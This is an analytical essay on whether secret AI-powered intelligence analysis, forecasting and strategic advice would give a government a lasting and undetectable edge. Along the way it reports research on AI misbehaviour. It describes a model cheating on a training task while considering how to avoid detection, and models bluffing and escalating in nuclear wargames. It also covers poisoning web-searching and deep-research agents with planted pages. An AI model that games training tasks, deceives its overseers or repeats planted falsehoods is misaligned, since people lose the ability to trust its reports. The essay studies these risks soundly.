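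The second complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices, which would make them look skilled because market prices are good forecasts. For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus tested this on about 423,000 forecasts, and 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on the index when they weren't given the market price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 when they were. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9. Good Judgment's suspicion is therefore justified for most AI entries, and if anything understates the problem.

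Copying the prices doesn't explain the top result. Cassi's system scored about 5.7 points above what copying would earn, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored about 4.7 above. Neither lead is statistically significant after a strict correction for running 527 tests at once. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had the best score.

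Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did only as well as the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters, by contrast, were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. This gave them only a tiny advantage in Brier score, since a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064 instead of 0. If the Fed had held rates, they would have scored 1, the worst possible. The stronger argument is Good Judgment's claim that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

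An intelligence agency can't assume that an AI system will be as accurate on secret questions as it is on questions with a public market, where the price already reflects the forecasts of thousands of people. Nobody runs a public market on whether the neighbour's energy ministry will accept a ten-year contract. But the agency has intercepts that no forecaster in these contests could see. Public tests don't show whether the intercepts make up for the missing market prices.

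Superforecasters and AI systems can also be wrong together. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that both have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In the summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during 2026. AI did solve one, so that forecast scores 0.90. Base rates are a poor guide to unprecedented events, which are the events governments most want to be warned about.

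### "If we do X, what follows?"

The contests mostly test predictions of whether something will happen, but a minister planning a negotiation needs to know what will happen under each available choice. For example, the minister may need to know whether the other side will walk out if the opening demand is high, or pay more if offered ten years. These are conditional forecasts, and they connect analysis to decision support. De Neufville makes a similar point from experience, saying that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome because they also need to know why it is likely and what would change it.

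AI makes such questions affordable to answer. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while several companies already sell conditional forecasts by AI. It is much less clear whether these forecasts are good. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute, who are preparing a new test, told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that AI is probably still worse at this than top superforecasters.

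Forecasts of how different options would turn out are hard to score because only the chosen option is tried. If a minister uses an AI system to compare five opening offers, the system will produce five forecasts, but only the forecast for the offer the minister makes can be checked against the result. The other four could be badly wrong without anyone finding out, even if one of them led the minister to reject a good offer.

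A deeper problem is that a correct conditional forecast can still be bad advice. Suppose the neighbour is short of gas in half of all years, and accepts a high price 90% of the time in those years and 30% of the time in others. Delaying the talks has no effect, but ministers tend to delay when they sense weakness, so they delay in 80% of the short years and 20% of the others. The neighbour then accepts after 78% of delays and only 42% of prompt talks. The forecast "If we delay, there is a 78% chance that they accept" is perfectly calibrated, but a minister who delays because of it gains nothing.

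The minister wants a causal forecast, which compares the same situation with and without the delay. One approach is to include more circumstances, such as gas stocks, weather and the date of the next election, and check whether delay still makes a difference when these stay the same. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but not for software. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though no study shows how well it works. The approach also depends on thinking of the right circumstances.

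The institute tests causal forecasts using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, then compare the decision's measured effect with the AI's prediction. The method will show whether AI systems can distinguish what a decision causes from what merely follows it, but not whether that skill carries over from a game to the work of a foreign ministry.

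### Strategy in simulated crises

Besides making good conditional forecasts, a strategist has to think of options, hide intentions and adjust when the other side does. Researchers have mostly studied these other abilities by putting language models into fictional crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a list of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

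The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Much of it reads like the work of a trained strategist. One model wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". The models bluffed, tracked each other's reliability and discussed how their own reputations looked to their opponents. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

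Claude won 67% of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini won 33%. But the ranking depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. A government that had tested the models only with deadlines, or only without them, would have picked the wrong adviser for the other kind of crisis.

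Payne's experiment measures how three models behave against each other under rules he designed. People didn't play, so the win rates can't show whether any model is better than a competent human. Payne also finds patterns that match classic theories of commitment, escalation and misperception, but the models were almost certainly trained on those theories and on decades of commentary about them. They may have worked out the logic of a crisis or may be writing what strategists usually write.

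A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), measures what models tend to recommend and how stable their recommendations are. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, with no correct answers, about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They placed different countries in the decision-maker's role, varied some of the wording, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

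In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for the model ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time.

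Some of that disagreement comes from the method, since the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes answers vary. An agency could get steadier advice by asking a model a hundred times and taking the most common answer, but that advice could still be bad, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether recommendations are good. It does show that the choice of model, and even a sentence in the briefing, can change the advice a minister receives.

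*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students, using four simulations that American universities had already run on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The models read the same briefings as the students and chose from the same menus of economic, security and political actions. They picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% of the time in the second, after the scenario had developed.

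Each menu had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students' choices about 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched them about that often. Solopova and colleagues point out that they measured how similar the models' choices were to the students', not how good they were. The students were not experienced diplomats, and a brilliant strategist might have disagreed with them just as often. The models' explanations focused on stability and cooperation and contained little about how to outwit an opponent. Payne's models, which had a rival to defeat and a private channel for their real moves, wrote almost entirely about outwitting that rival. The setting seems to affect how much the models reason about strategy, so it is risky to generalise from any one simulation.

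Jensen and colleagues also describe an earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared models with national-security experts. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the scenario changed. The experts' choices again served as a reference point, but nobody knows whether they would have led to a better outcome.

None of these studies scores strategy papers against outcomes, as can be done with forecasts. If a forecaster argues persuasively for 90% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier score gets worse, and a few hundred questions are enough to distinguish accurate forecasters from those who are only persuasive. Language models are extremely good at producing arguments that sound right, so the quality of the writing is even weaker evidence of a sound strategy when the writer is a model than when it is a person.

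### Diplomacy

Games against people can measure an AI's skill at strategy and diplomacy. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players run the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises. Players need allies to get far, but most eventually betray one.

Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, combined a language model that wrote messages to the other players with a planning program that predicted their moves and chose Cicero's. It played 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people, who didn't know they were playing a machine. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

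Cicero's score doesn't show how much of its success came from talking. Payne notes that earlier systems had already reached superhuman play in versions of the game without communication. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen more games with Cicero and studied the messages. They concluded that it consistently outplayed people on the board but was weaker at persuasion and deception. A foreign ministry with a system like that would get excellent planning but mediocre diplomacy. This might be enough for a ministry that wants to keep the system secret, because a human minister can do the talking.

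*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Much the same is true of human negotiators. Because the AI agents bargained only with each other, the competition could show which instructions work best but not whether AI bargains better than a skilled person.

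In bargaining experiments, researchers usually tell each side how many points every possible deal is worth to it, so that they can add up the points afterwards. In the gas talks, the minister's hardest problem is finding out what a deal is worth to the neighbour, and perhaps even to the minister's own country ten years from now. Real delegations also meet again, remember insults and answer to parliaments. None of these experiments measured the quality of AI advice in talks between governments.

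### Where AI is level, ahead or untested

There is good evidence that the best AI systems match elite human forecasters at one kind of task, giving probabilities for public events that will have a clear result within months. Two organisations using different methods found them about level in 2026, and the Metaculus comparison doesn't depend on old human scores. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. As with locating photographs, a holder would need a better system than its rivals can buy.

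AI is clearly faster and cheaper than human forecasters. An agency whose best forecasters once answered twenty questions a month could have a similarly accurate system answer twenty thousand, including questions that once seemed too minor to ask. AI may also be more accurate than superforecasters on questions drawn from data series, and it has beaten most people at the tactical side of Diplomacy. Public contests have not yet revealed a limit to AI's accuracy, and better systems could pass the superforecasters' score, which is only a human benchmark.

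Researchers have measured very little of how well AI does the work that would matter most to a holder of this advantage. They have only begun to test whether it can predict the effects of a government's own choices. There are no public scores for forecasts made from intercepts and agents' reports, and no trial has compared negotiations run on AI advice with similar ones run without it. An agency could privately test a system's forecasts by having it work from secret files and checking its predictions against what happened. The agency would then know how good its analysis was, while its rivals would still be looking at the public leaderboards.

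## What keeps better analysis from becoming better decisions?

AI analysis helps a minister only if the stored material is genuine and contains the answer, the AI reads it correctly, the paper arrives in time, and the minister acts on it. If each of these five conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only about a third of the time. A better AI model mainly raises the chance that the AI reads the material correctly.

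### Hidden facts and undecided outcomes

In the gas example, somebody knows how much gas the neighbour has in storage today and is keeping the figure secret. Not even the neighbour's president knows yet whether the country will sign a contract in November. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, would call the storage figure a puzzle and the signature a mystery. He explains in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* that a puzzle has an answer, even if the analyst can't find it. The answer to a mystery depends on events that haven't happened yet, so an analyst can only work out which factors matter and how they might interact.

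Even a puzzle can't be solved if the data hold no trace of the answer. Suppose the neighbour may have a secret emergency contract with a third country, agreed in person and recorded on one sheet of paper. Using Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the initial odds that the contract exists by a ratio: the probability of intercepting these particular calls if there is a contract, divided by the probability of intercepting them if there isn't. If the officials on the phone know nothing about the contract, they would make the same calls either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

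The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this result. If an analysis *A* depends on a fact *X* only through the data *D*, then *I*(*X*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*), where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No method of analyzing *D* can yield more information about *X* than *D* already contains.

Human analysts may be far below that limit, however. Most secrets leave some trace. A ministry with an emergency contract, for example, might stop asking for quotes on shipped gas. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will be able to infer protected information from unprotected information. They suggest that, in the extreme case, it might approximate what ministers said in a closed meeting that no one had spied on. Technical secrets may be even more exposed,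 because they are facts about mathematics or the physical world that anyone clever enough can discover. GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. Pruet and colleagues present all this as an open question, and they report no test of how well AI can reconstruct a real government's secrets.

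In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) expects that only human agents will be able to obtain some information, including files on computers with no network connection and the intentions of foreign leaders. He is a former CIA case officer arguing for the value of case officers, but the inequality supports his claim wherever a secret has left no trace.

Some questions are partly puzzle and partly mystery. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* recounts Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's reply when members of Congress complained that the United States had failed to foresee the 1974 coup in Portugal: "Why the hell should we know better than the government that's being overthrown?" An intercept might have revealed the plotters' plan, but it could not have shown whether the plan would succeed.

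AI can still help with mysteries. Treverton points out that they often come with too much information, and AI is good at sorting through it. The holder can also influence the result, since the minister's offer affects whether the neighbour signs. But to choose an offer, the minister needs to know how each one would change the odds, and there is little public evidence that AI can predict that.

### False material

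A rival can also put wrong answers into the data. This is easiest on subjects that few people have written about, where one false page may be most of what a search finds. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT-5.2 write a web page for each of 56 such subjects. Some of the pages had features that make a page look reliable, namely a summary near the top, exactly three statistics, citations and correct technical vocabulary. If only three public pages mention the compressor at the neighbour's storage site, the neighbour can publish more false pages than that in an afternoon.

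AI research agents, which run many searches and then write a report, do not reliably catch credible but misleading material. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a test of six combinations of open-source software and language models, plus one commercial system, using 5,933 pieces of such material. Even limited exposure could lead an agent to include the material's false conclusion in its final report. Defences applied before and after the research made this less common but did not eliminate it.

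Intelligence agencies check sources more carefully than a typical web user does, but published research offers them little help. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, found only one paper that directly measured how often such an AI system makes things up. None of the surveyed papers proposed a complete method for checking facts across sources, tracking where information came from and detecting planted material.

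Secret sources are vulnerable to AI-generated fakes too. Mulligan imagines a state that uses AI to generate ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. If the fakes are perfect, an agency can't tell them from the real calls, which make up only one in eleven of the total. If the agency has software that recognises 90% of the real calls, the software must also reject 99% of the fakes for nine in ten of the calls it accepts to be genuine. A paid informant could also give a language model the names of his colleagues, the structure of the office and his own past reports, and get back plausible secrets to sell.

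But deception on this scale is hard to sustain. The fake calls have to match the satellite pictures, the shipping records and one another, and AI is good at finding contradictions across a large archive. The neighbour also can't plant anything in recordings the agency made three years ago. A human agent who knows which calls took place can help separate the real from the fake, even without knowing what was said. A holder with old archives and several independent kinds of sources is therefore much harder to fool than one whose AI mostly searches the web. Secrecy also helps, since a rival that doesn't suspect anyone is reading its traffic has less reason to fill it with lies, unless it is testing whether someone is listening.

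### Confident mistakes

A report based on genuine material can still be wrong, because language models often guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm, tests AI models on factual questions. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

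These figures count wrong answers only among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly. If one guesses wrong on 59% of the remaining 30 and declines to answer the others, it gives about 18 wrong answers, so about a fifth of the answers it gives are false. The other, with a rate of 4%, gives about one wrong answer. An agency can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing a model that declines to answer instead of guessing, or by training one to do so. But these rates come from questions with known answers, and nobody has published one for questions about intercepted calls.

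Analysts may not notice the mistakes that a better AI system still makes. A language model writes a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and people check less when a tool is usually right. The Harvard researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters using a high-quality AI system became careless and let it take over. If analysts do the same, weaker checking will cancel some of the benefit of a more accurate system.

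An AI system can also mislead without stating anything false. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out that the system chooses which reports to include and how to rank them before an analyst sees any. She compares this with Israel's failure to expect the attack of October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but it assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack before it had air superiority and that Syria wouldn't attack alone. It therefore gave too little weight to evidence of an attack. An AI system with a similar assumption built in could apply it to every report it handles.

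An agency can't adequately check an AI system's analysis just by reading the system's own explanation. Graves describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. While it did so, a tool that partly translates the model's internal activity into words indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. But an agency can examine an AI system in ways it can't examine a person. It can run the same files through a hundred copies of the system, remove one document and see whether the conclusion changes. Israel's commanders couldn't have their analysts redo the work as if they had never held the assumption about air superiority.

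### Leaders who hear and dismiss

Even a correct report may have no effect. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major intelligence failures are due primarily to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He therefore thought that investigators are mostly wrong to look for the clue that analysts missed, as they usually do after a disaster. He also argued that analysis and decision-making influence each other, rather than one finishing before the other begins, so a failure of intelligence is also a failure of policy.

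Betts thought that reorganising the agencies couldn't fix this. Popular remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or planning for the worst case, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems, including false alarms. In May 1973, Israel's commanders considered an attack more likely than they would in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. In October he was right but couldn't persuade his colleagues. Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm, because an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack.

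When Betts briefly served as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his job. If AI lets an agency write ten times as many good reports, ministers will have no more time to read them.

Political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) wrote in *The Politics and Psychology of Intelligence and Intelligence Reform* that policymakers say they want the best intelligence but in fact do not, because it often raises doubts and challenges their policies. Even good news can be unwelcome, as when the CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, which undercut his main reason for fighting there. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of Jervis's work, leaders also have a practical reason to avoid doubt, because it can spread to the people who have to carry out the policy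 and ruin it before it starts.

The Iraq war is the best-documented recent case. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017) notes that American and British intelligence overstated the evidence on Iraq's weapons but correctly judged that Saddam Hussein's ties to terrorists were minimal and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after him. Neither judgement affected the leaders' decisions. The paper also concludes that by the end of 2002, American intelligence officers realised that the war would happen whatever they said, and essentially stopped doing serious, unbiased work. Leaders who ignore analysis can therefore make it worse. A better AI model wouldn't necessarily have helped, because someone would still have had to ask it unwelcome questions.

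Betts and Jervis may be too pessimistic for this purpose. Jervis himself observes that scholars rarely study successes in detail, so the cases they know best are failures. Leaders may also be most stubborn about wars on which they have staked their careers, and more open to advice on questions such as gas prices. And a minister who skims a two-page paper might listen to an AI system that answers her own objections whenever she raises them.

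A record of accurate forecasts might also persuade a minister, but it can mislead. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war and said that he was wrong only twice. If he had forecast a 0% chance of war each year, his Brier score would have been about 0.04, which looks excellent even though his forecasts would have warned of neither war. A system that is available at any hour also lets a minister keep asking until she gets the answer she wants. She might not have to ask many times, since the models in the nuclear benchmark often changed their advice when asked the same question again.

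### Checks, clearances and habits

Reports also have to go through coordination and review. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now receive machine-generated connections in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to comment and for someone to check the sources and approve the product. If a report takes ten days, three of them for reading and drafting, a system that does both instantly only shortens the process to seven days. The CIA is still working out how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, and how much confidence to attach to it.

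Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than how fast capabilities improve. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. Much of strategy is open-ended. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared a force that can't absorb it to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

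Armed forces can move fast when they want to. The Cipher Brief reports that in Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day American air campaign against Iran, AI combined targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. But choosing targets is a repetitive job with an established procedure, and the number of targets struck doesn't show how many were the right choices.

The argument that institutions slow adoption is also weaker for a group that holds the AI secretly than for society as a whole. A hospital system has to retrain thousands of people, while such a group might need only 30 analysts, a secure computer room and one minister who trusts them. It could skip most of the process for clearing reports, but it would lose the checks that catch planted documents and overconfident guesses unless it built faster ones.

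### How long a lead would last

Even a holder that solves all these problems has a limited time to benefit. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that only a few countries produce the most advanced models but many groups are not far behind, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Mulligan compares intelligence with betting on horses. Gamblers who used data and statistical methods made enormous profits in the 1980s, but every serious bettor now has those methods, so the odds reflect them and they no longer give anyone an advantage.

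Public comparisons can misstate the gap because they cover only released models. Suppose rivals match a laboratory's released models after six months, and the laboratory uses each new model privately for four months before releasing it. Its real lead is ten months, although outsiders would measure six. But if the rivals also keep their best models private for four months, the real lead is six months. A laboratory can't be sure how far ahead it is without knowing what its rivals have not released.

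A ten-month lead persists as long as both sides keep improving at the same pace. Slow institutions can extend it, because a rival that obtains an equally good model still has to learn to use it. Some gains also outlast the lead. For example, a ten-year gas contract stays in force after the neighbour's AI has caught up.

The value of ten months of progress is much less certain. Pruet and colleagues describe one way a small lead could matter a great deal. Some plans contain traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. If a trap takes six decisions to close and a rival can reliably look only four ahead, the rival may walk into it. A slight improvement in planning could therefore give one side a whole new set of options. This works best where each response is predictable, as in logistics. In diplomacy, if a system predicts each response correctly 80%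 of the time, it gets all six right only 26% of the time.

### Unused advice

These obstacles also leave a rival less to detect. In the earlier example, better forecasts raised the minister's average gain from $10 million to $20 million per decision. If she uses them in only a quarter of her decisions, the average gain is $12.5 million, and the neighbour has only a quarter as much unusual success to notice, because advice she ignores doesn't change what she does.

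A rival that sees nothing unusual can't conclude that the other side's analysis is ordinary. Anyone who judged American and British intelligence in 2003 by their governments' plans for Iraq after the invasion would have wrongly thought that the analysts hadn't foreseen how hard the country would be to govern.

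## Why would such a gain leave few outward traces?

A rival may notice very little even when a minister follows good advice. Analysis and planning produce almost nothing an outsider could photograph or intercept, and their results look much like those of luck or ordinary competence.

### Old material and closed rooms

Targets can often detect intelligence collection. According to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), American satellites spotted India preparing a nuclear test in 1995, and India called it off under American pressure. From that pressure, India could infer that someone had seen the preparations. When India tested in May 1998, American intelligence gave no warning. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) attributed this partly to India's good knowledge of the satellites, which let it schedule work for when they were not overhead or when sandstorms blocked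 their view.

A rival cannot schedule its work to avoid a search of old pictures. An agency can run a better model over ten years of images of the same desert without changing a satellite's orbit or turning an antenna. In the gas example, the neighbour has no way to learn that the agency has transcribed its 2023 calls again, because the agency intercepted them years ago. This applies only to stored material. If the new transcripts lead the agency to photograph a different building or tap a different line, the rival has another chance to notice.

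The analysis also happens on secure computers. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon runs commercial AI models on its classified systems. Outsiders know more about this than usual because the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. He said soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster.

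So a rival could find out who supplies the models and which ones soldiers like, but not what anyone asked the models or learned from them. Even the supplier's name is weak evidence of what an agency can do. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because staff can't build agents on the Pentagon's unclassified platform.

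Laboratories can also keep a result quiet. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had made the discoveries "in recent months", told the US government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public found out because those who knew chose to announce it, and nobody can count the discoveries that are kept secret. But two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, so such a secret may not last long.

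### Decisions that look ordinary

The secure room produces a choice, usually one that a capable human team could have made. An experienced adviser might suggest opening with a high price, offering a ten-year contract or waiting for the first frost.

Some chess players cheat by taking moves from software that plays better than any human, which creates a similar problem that researchers can measure. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) set two equally weak programs against each other and let a far stronger one choose a few of one side's moves. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, that side averaged 0.515 without help, 0.705 with one well-timed move from the stronger program, and 0.822 with two. Help at a random moment made almost no difference. A couple of good decisions at the right time can therefore change the result even when the rest of the play is mediocre.

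In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) simulated 40-game chess matches and tested whether they could detect cheating from the quality of the moves. If a player had help on five or fewer of the 40 moves in each game, the test had essentially no chance of detecting it. With help on 12 moves, the test detected the cheating 79% of the time, and with help on 20 it always did. The exact threshold depends on how Turk and Polson assumed a cheat would behave, since the players were simulated.

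Chess is also much easier to investigate than diplomacy, because every move is on record and a strong program can grade it against all the alternatives. No program can reliably grade the minister's second offer for the neighbour.

The neighbour sees the offer the minister made but not the five she discarded, so it can't tell whether she found something clever or took the only option she had. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead people. In 1960 President Eisenhower publicly cut off imports of Cuban sugar, while the CIA secretly organised exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. American intelligence had privately judged that Castro would almost certainly last out the year despite the economic pressure. Outsiders could see the pressure but not that judgement. In January 1961 one exile leader dismissed the idea of military intervention and said that Castro would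 probably fall within three months because the economy was paralysed.

A strategy that no human team would have found might be easier to spot because it could look strange, but a rival would have reason to worry only if strange offers kept working. Ministers often make strange offers anyway, to please a coalition partner or by mistake.

### Losses that never happen

Much of the value of good intelligence lies in the disasters it prevents. During the Second World War, the Allies read German submarines' position reports and steered merchant ships around the submarines. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, estimates that these decrypts saved 421 ships between December 1942 and the end of the war by helping the Allies reroute ships and sink submarines. Without the decrypts, Allied losses in that period would have been about two-thirds higher.

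A submarine crew that finds an empty stretch of sea cannot tell whether a convoy has changed course or was never coming. German commanders knew how many ships they had sunk, but not how many they would have sunk if their messages had not been decrypted. To arrive at the figure of 421, Oehlen had to digitise 43,272 decrypted messages, link them to records of individual ships and submarines, and simulate how the campaign would have gone without the decrypts.

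Avoided losses in diplomacy are even harder to see. Suppose the minister learns from old intercepts that a pipeline contractor is close to bankruptcy, and she quietly gives the work to someone else. Newspapers would not report that she had avoided a bad contract. A rival might notice that her government makes few expensive mistakes, but it couldn't tell whether that was unusual without knowing how many to expect.

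The results a rival can see also depend on many things besides judgement. For example, whether a demand for a higher gas price succeeds can depend on how cold December is, however well or badly the demand was judged. Oehlen argues that merchant shipping looked similarly noisy to the Germans, with "a myriad of different causes" behind its ups and downs.

One good result should therefore barely change a rival's mind. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the minister has secret AI, and that the AI would raise her chance of winning a contest from 50% to 60%. If she wins, the neighbour should use Bayes' rule to raise his estimate from 10% to just under 12%.

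### Counting wins

The neighbour could tally results over many contests instead of judging each one alone. If a state normally wins half of its comparable contests, and secret AI raises this to 60%, how many contests would the neighbour have to watch to notice the change?

It depends on how many mistakes the observer will accept. Suppose it wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no AI, and an 80% chance of detecting the AI when there is. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a suitable formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page for factories that want to know whether their defect rate has gone up. With *p*₀ as the normal win rate and *p*₁ as the rate with AI, the number of contests is:

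*N* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Over *N* contests, the observed win rate varies by chance around the true rate *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). The observer sets the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the normal rate of 50%, because chance alone pushes the observed rate past that point only 5% of the time. For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, the true rate with AI, 60%, must lie 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold, with this standard deviation calculated at *p* = 60%. The two distances must add up to the gap between 50% and 60%, and solving for *N* gives the formula.

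With these numbers, the first term is 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.823 and the second is 0.842 × 0.490 = 0.412, which add up to 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 gives 12.35, and squaring that gives about 153 contests. The alarm would go off at a win rate of about 57%, or 87 wins. NIST also recommends correcting for the fact that wins come in whole numbers, which raises the total to about 163 contests.

The International Crisis Behavior Project's dataset, *Version 16* (2025), lists 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, or about 49 a decade worldwide. A state involved in one in ten of them would face about five a decade.

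| Win rate with AI | Contests needed | Years needed at five contests a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 616 | about 1,230 |
| 60% | 153 | about 306 |
| 70% | 37 | about 74 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of contests needed to detect it, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the advantage. Counting major negotiations too might give a busy state 20 contests a decade, but it would still need more than 75 years to reach 153. Even a state that took part in every crisis on earth would need about 31 years, and a lead in AI may last less than a year.

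An observer who sees only ten contests would probably miss the advantage. To keep false alarms below 5%, the observer would have to require at least nine wins, since an evenly matched state would win eight or more 5.5% of the time by luck. A state with a true win rate of 60% wins nine or more only 4.6% of the time, so the observer would miss its advantage about 95% of the time. At a true win rate of 70%, the observer would still miss it about 85% of the time. Using Bayes' rule instead helps little. If the state wins six of the ten, an initial estimate of 10% that it has an advantage again rises only to about 12%, because the four losses are evidence against one.

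### An unknown starting point

All these figures overstate the observer's ability to detect a gain, because they are calculated as if it knew that the state would normally win half its contests. Nobody records that rate, and a rival might reasonably put it anywhere between 50% and 60%.

Suppose a rival considers normal win rates of 50%, 55% and 60% equally likely for a state, and believes that secret AI would add ten percentage points to any of them. After watching a million contests, the rival is certain that the state wins 60%. The state could have a normal rate of 60% and no AI, or a normal rate of 50% and secret AI. The rival gave this result a one-in-three chance whether or not the state had AI, so its estimate of the chance of AI does not change. More contests would measure the win rate more precisely but would not help the rival identify its cause. Only a rate above 60% would be suspicious,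 and a state with a normal rate of 50% could gain ten points without exceeding that.

An observer could compare the state's record with its own past, but this would take many more cases because the past success rate is also uncertain. Under the same error limits, the observer would need about 300 contests before the change and 300 after it to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one. The observer would also need to know roughly when the change happened, which the state is hiding.

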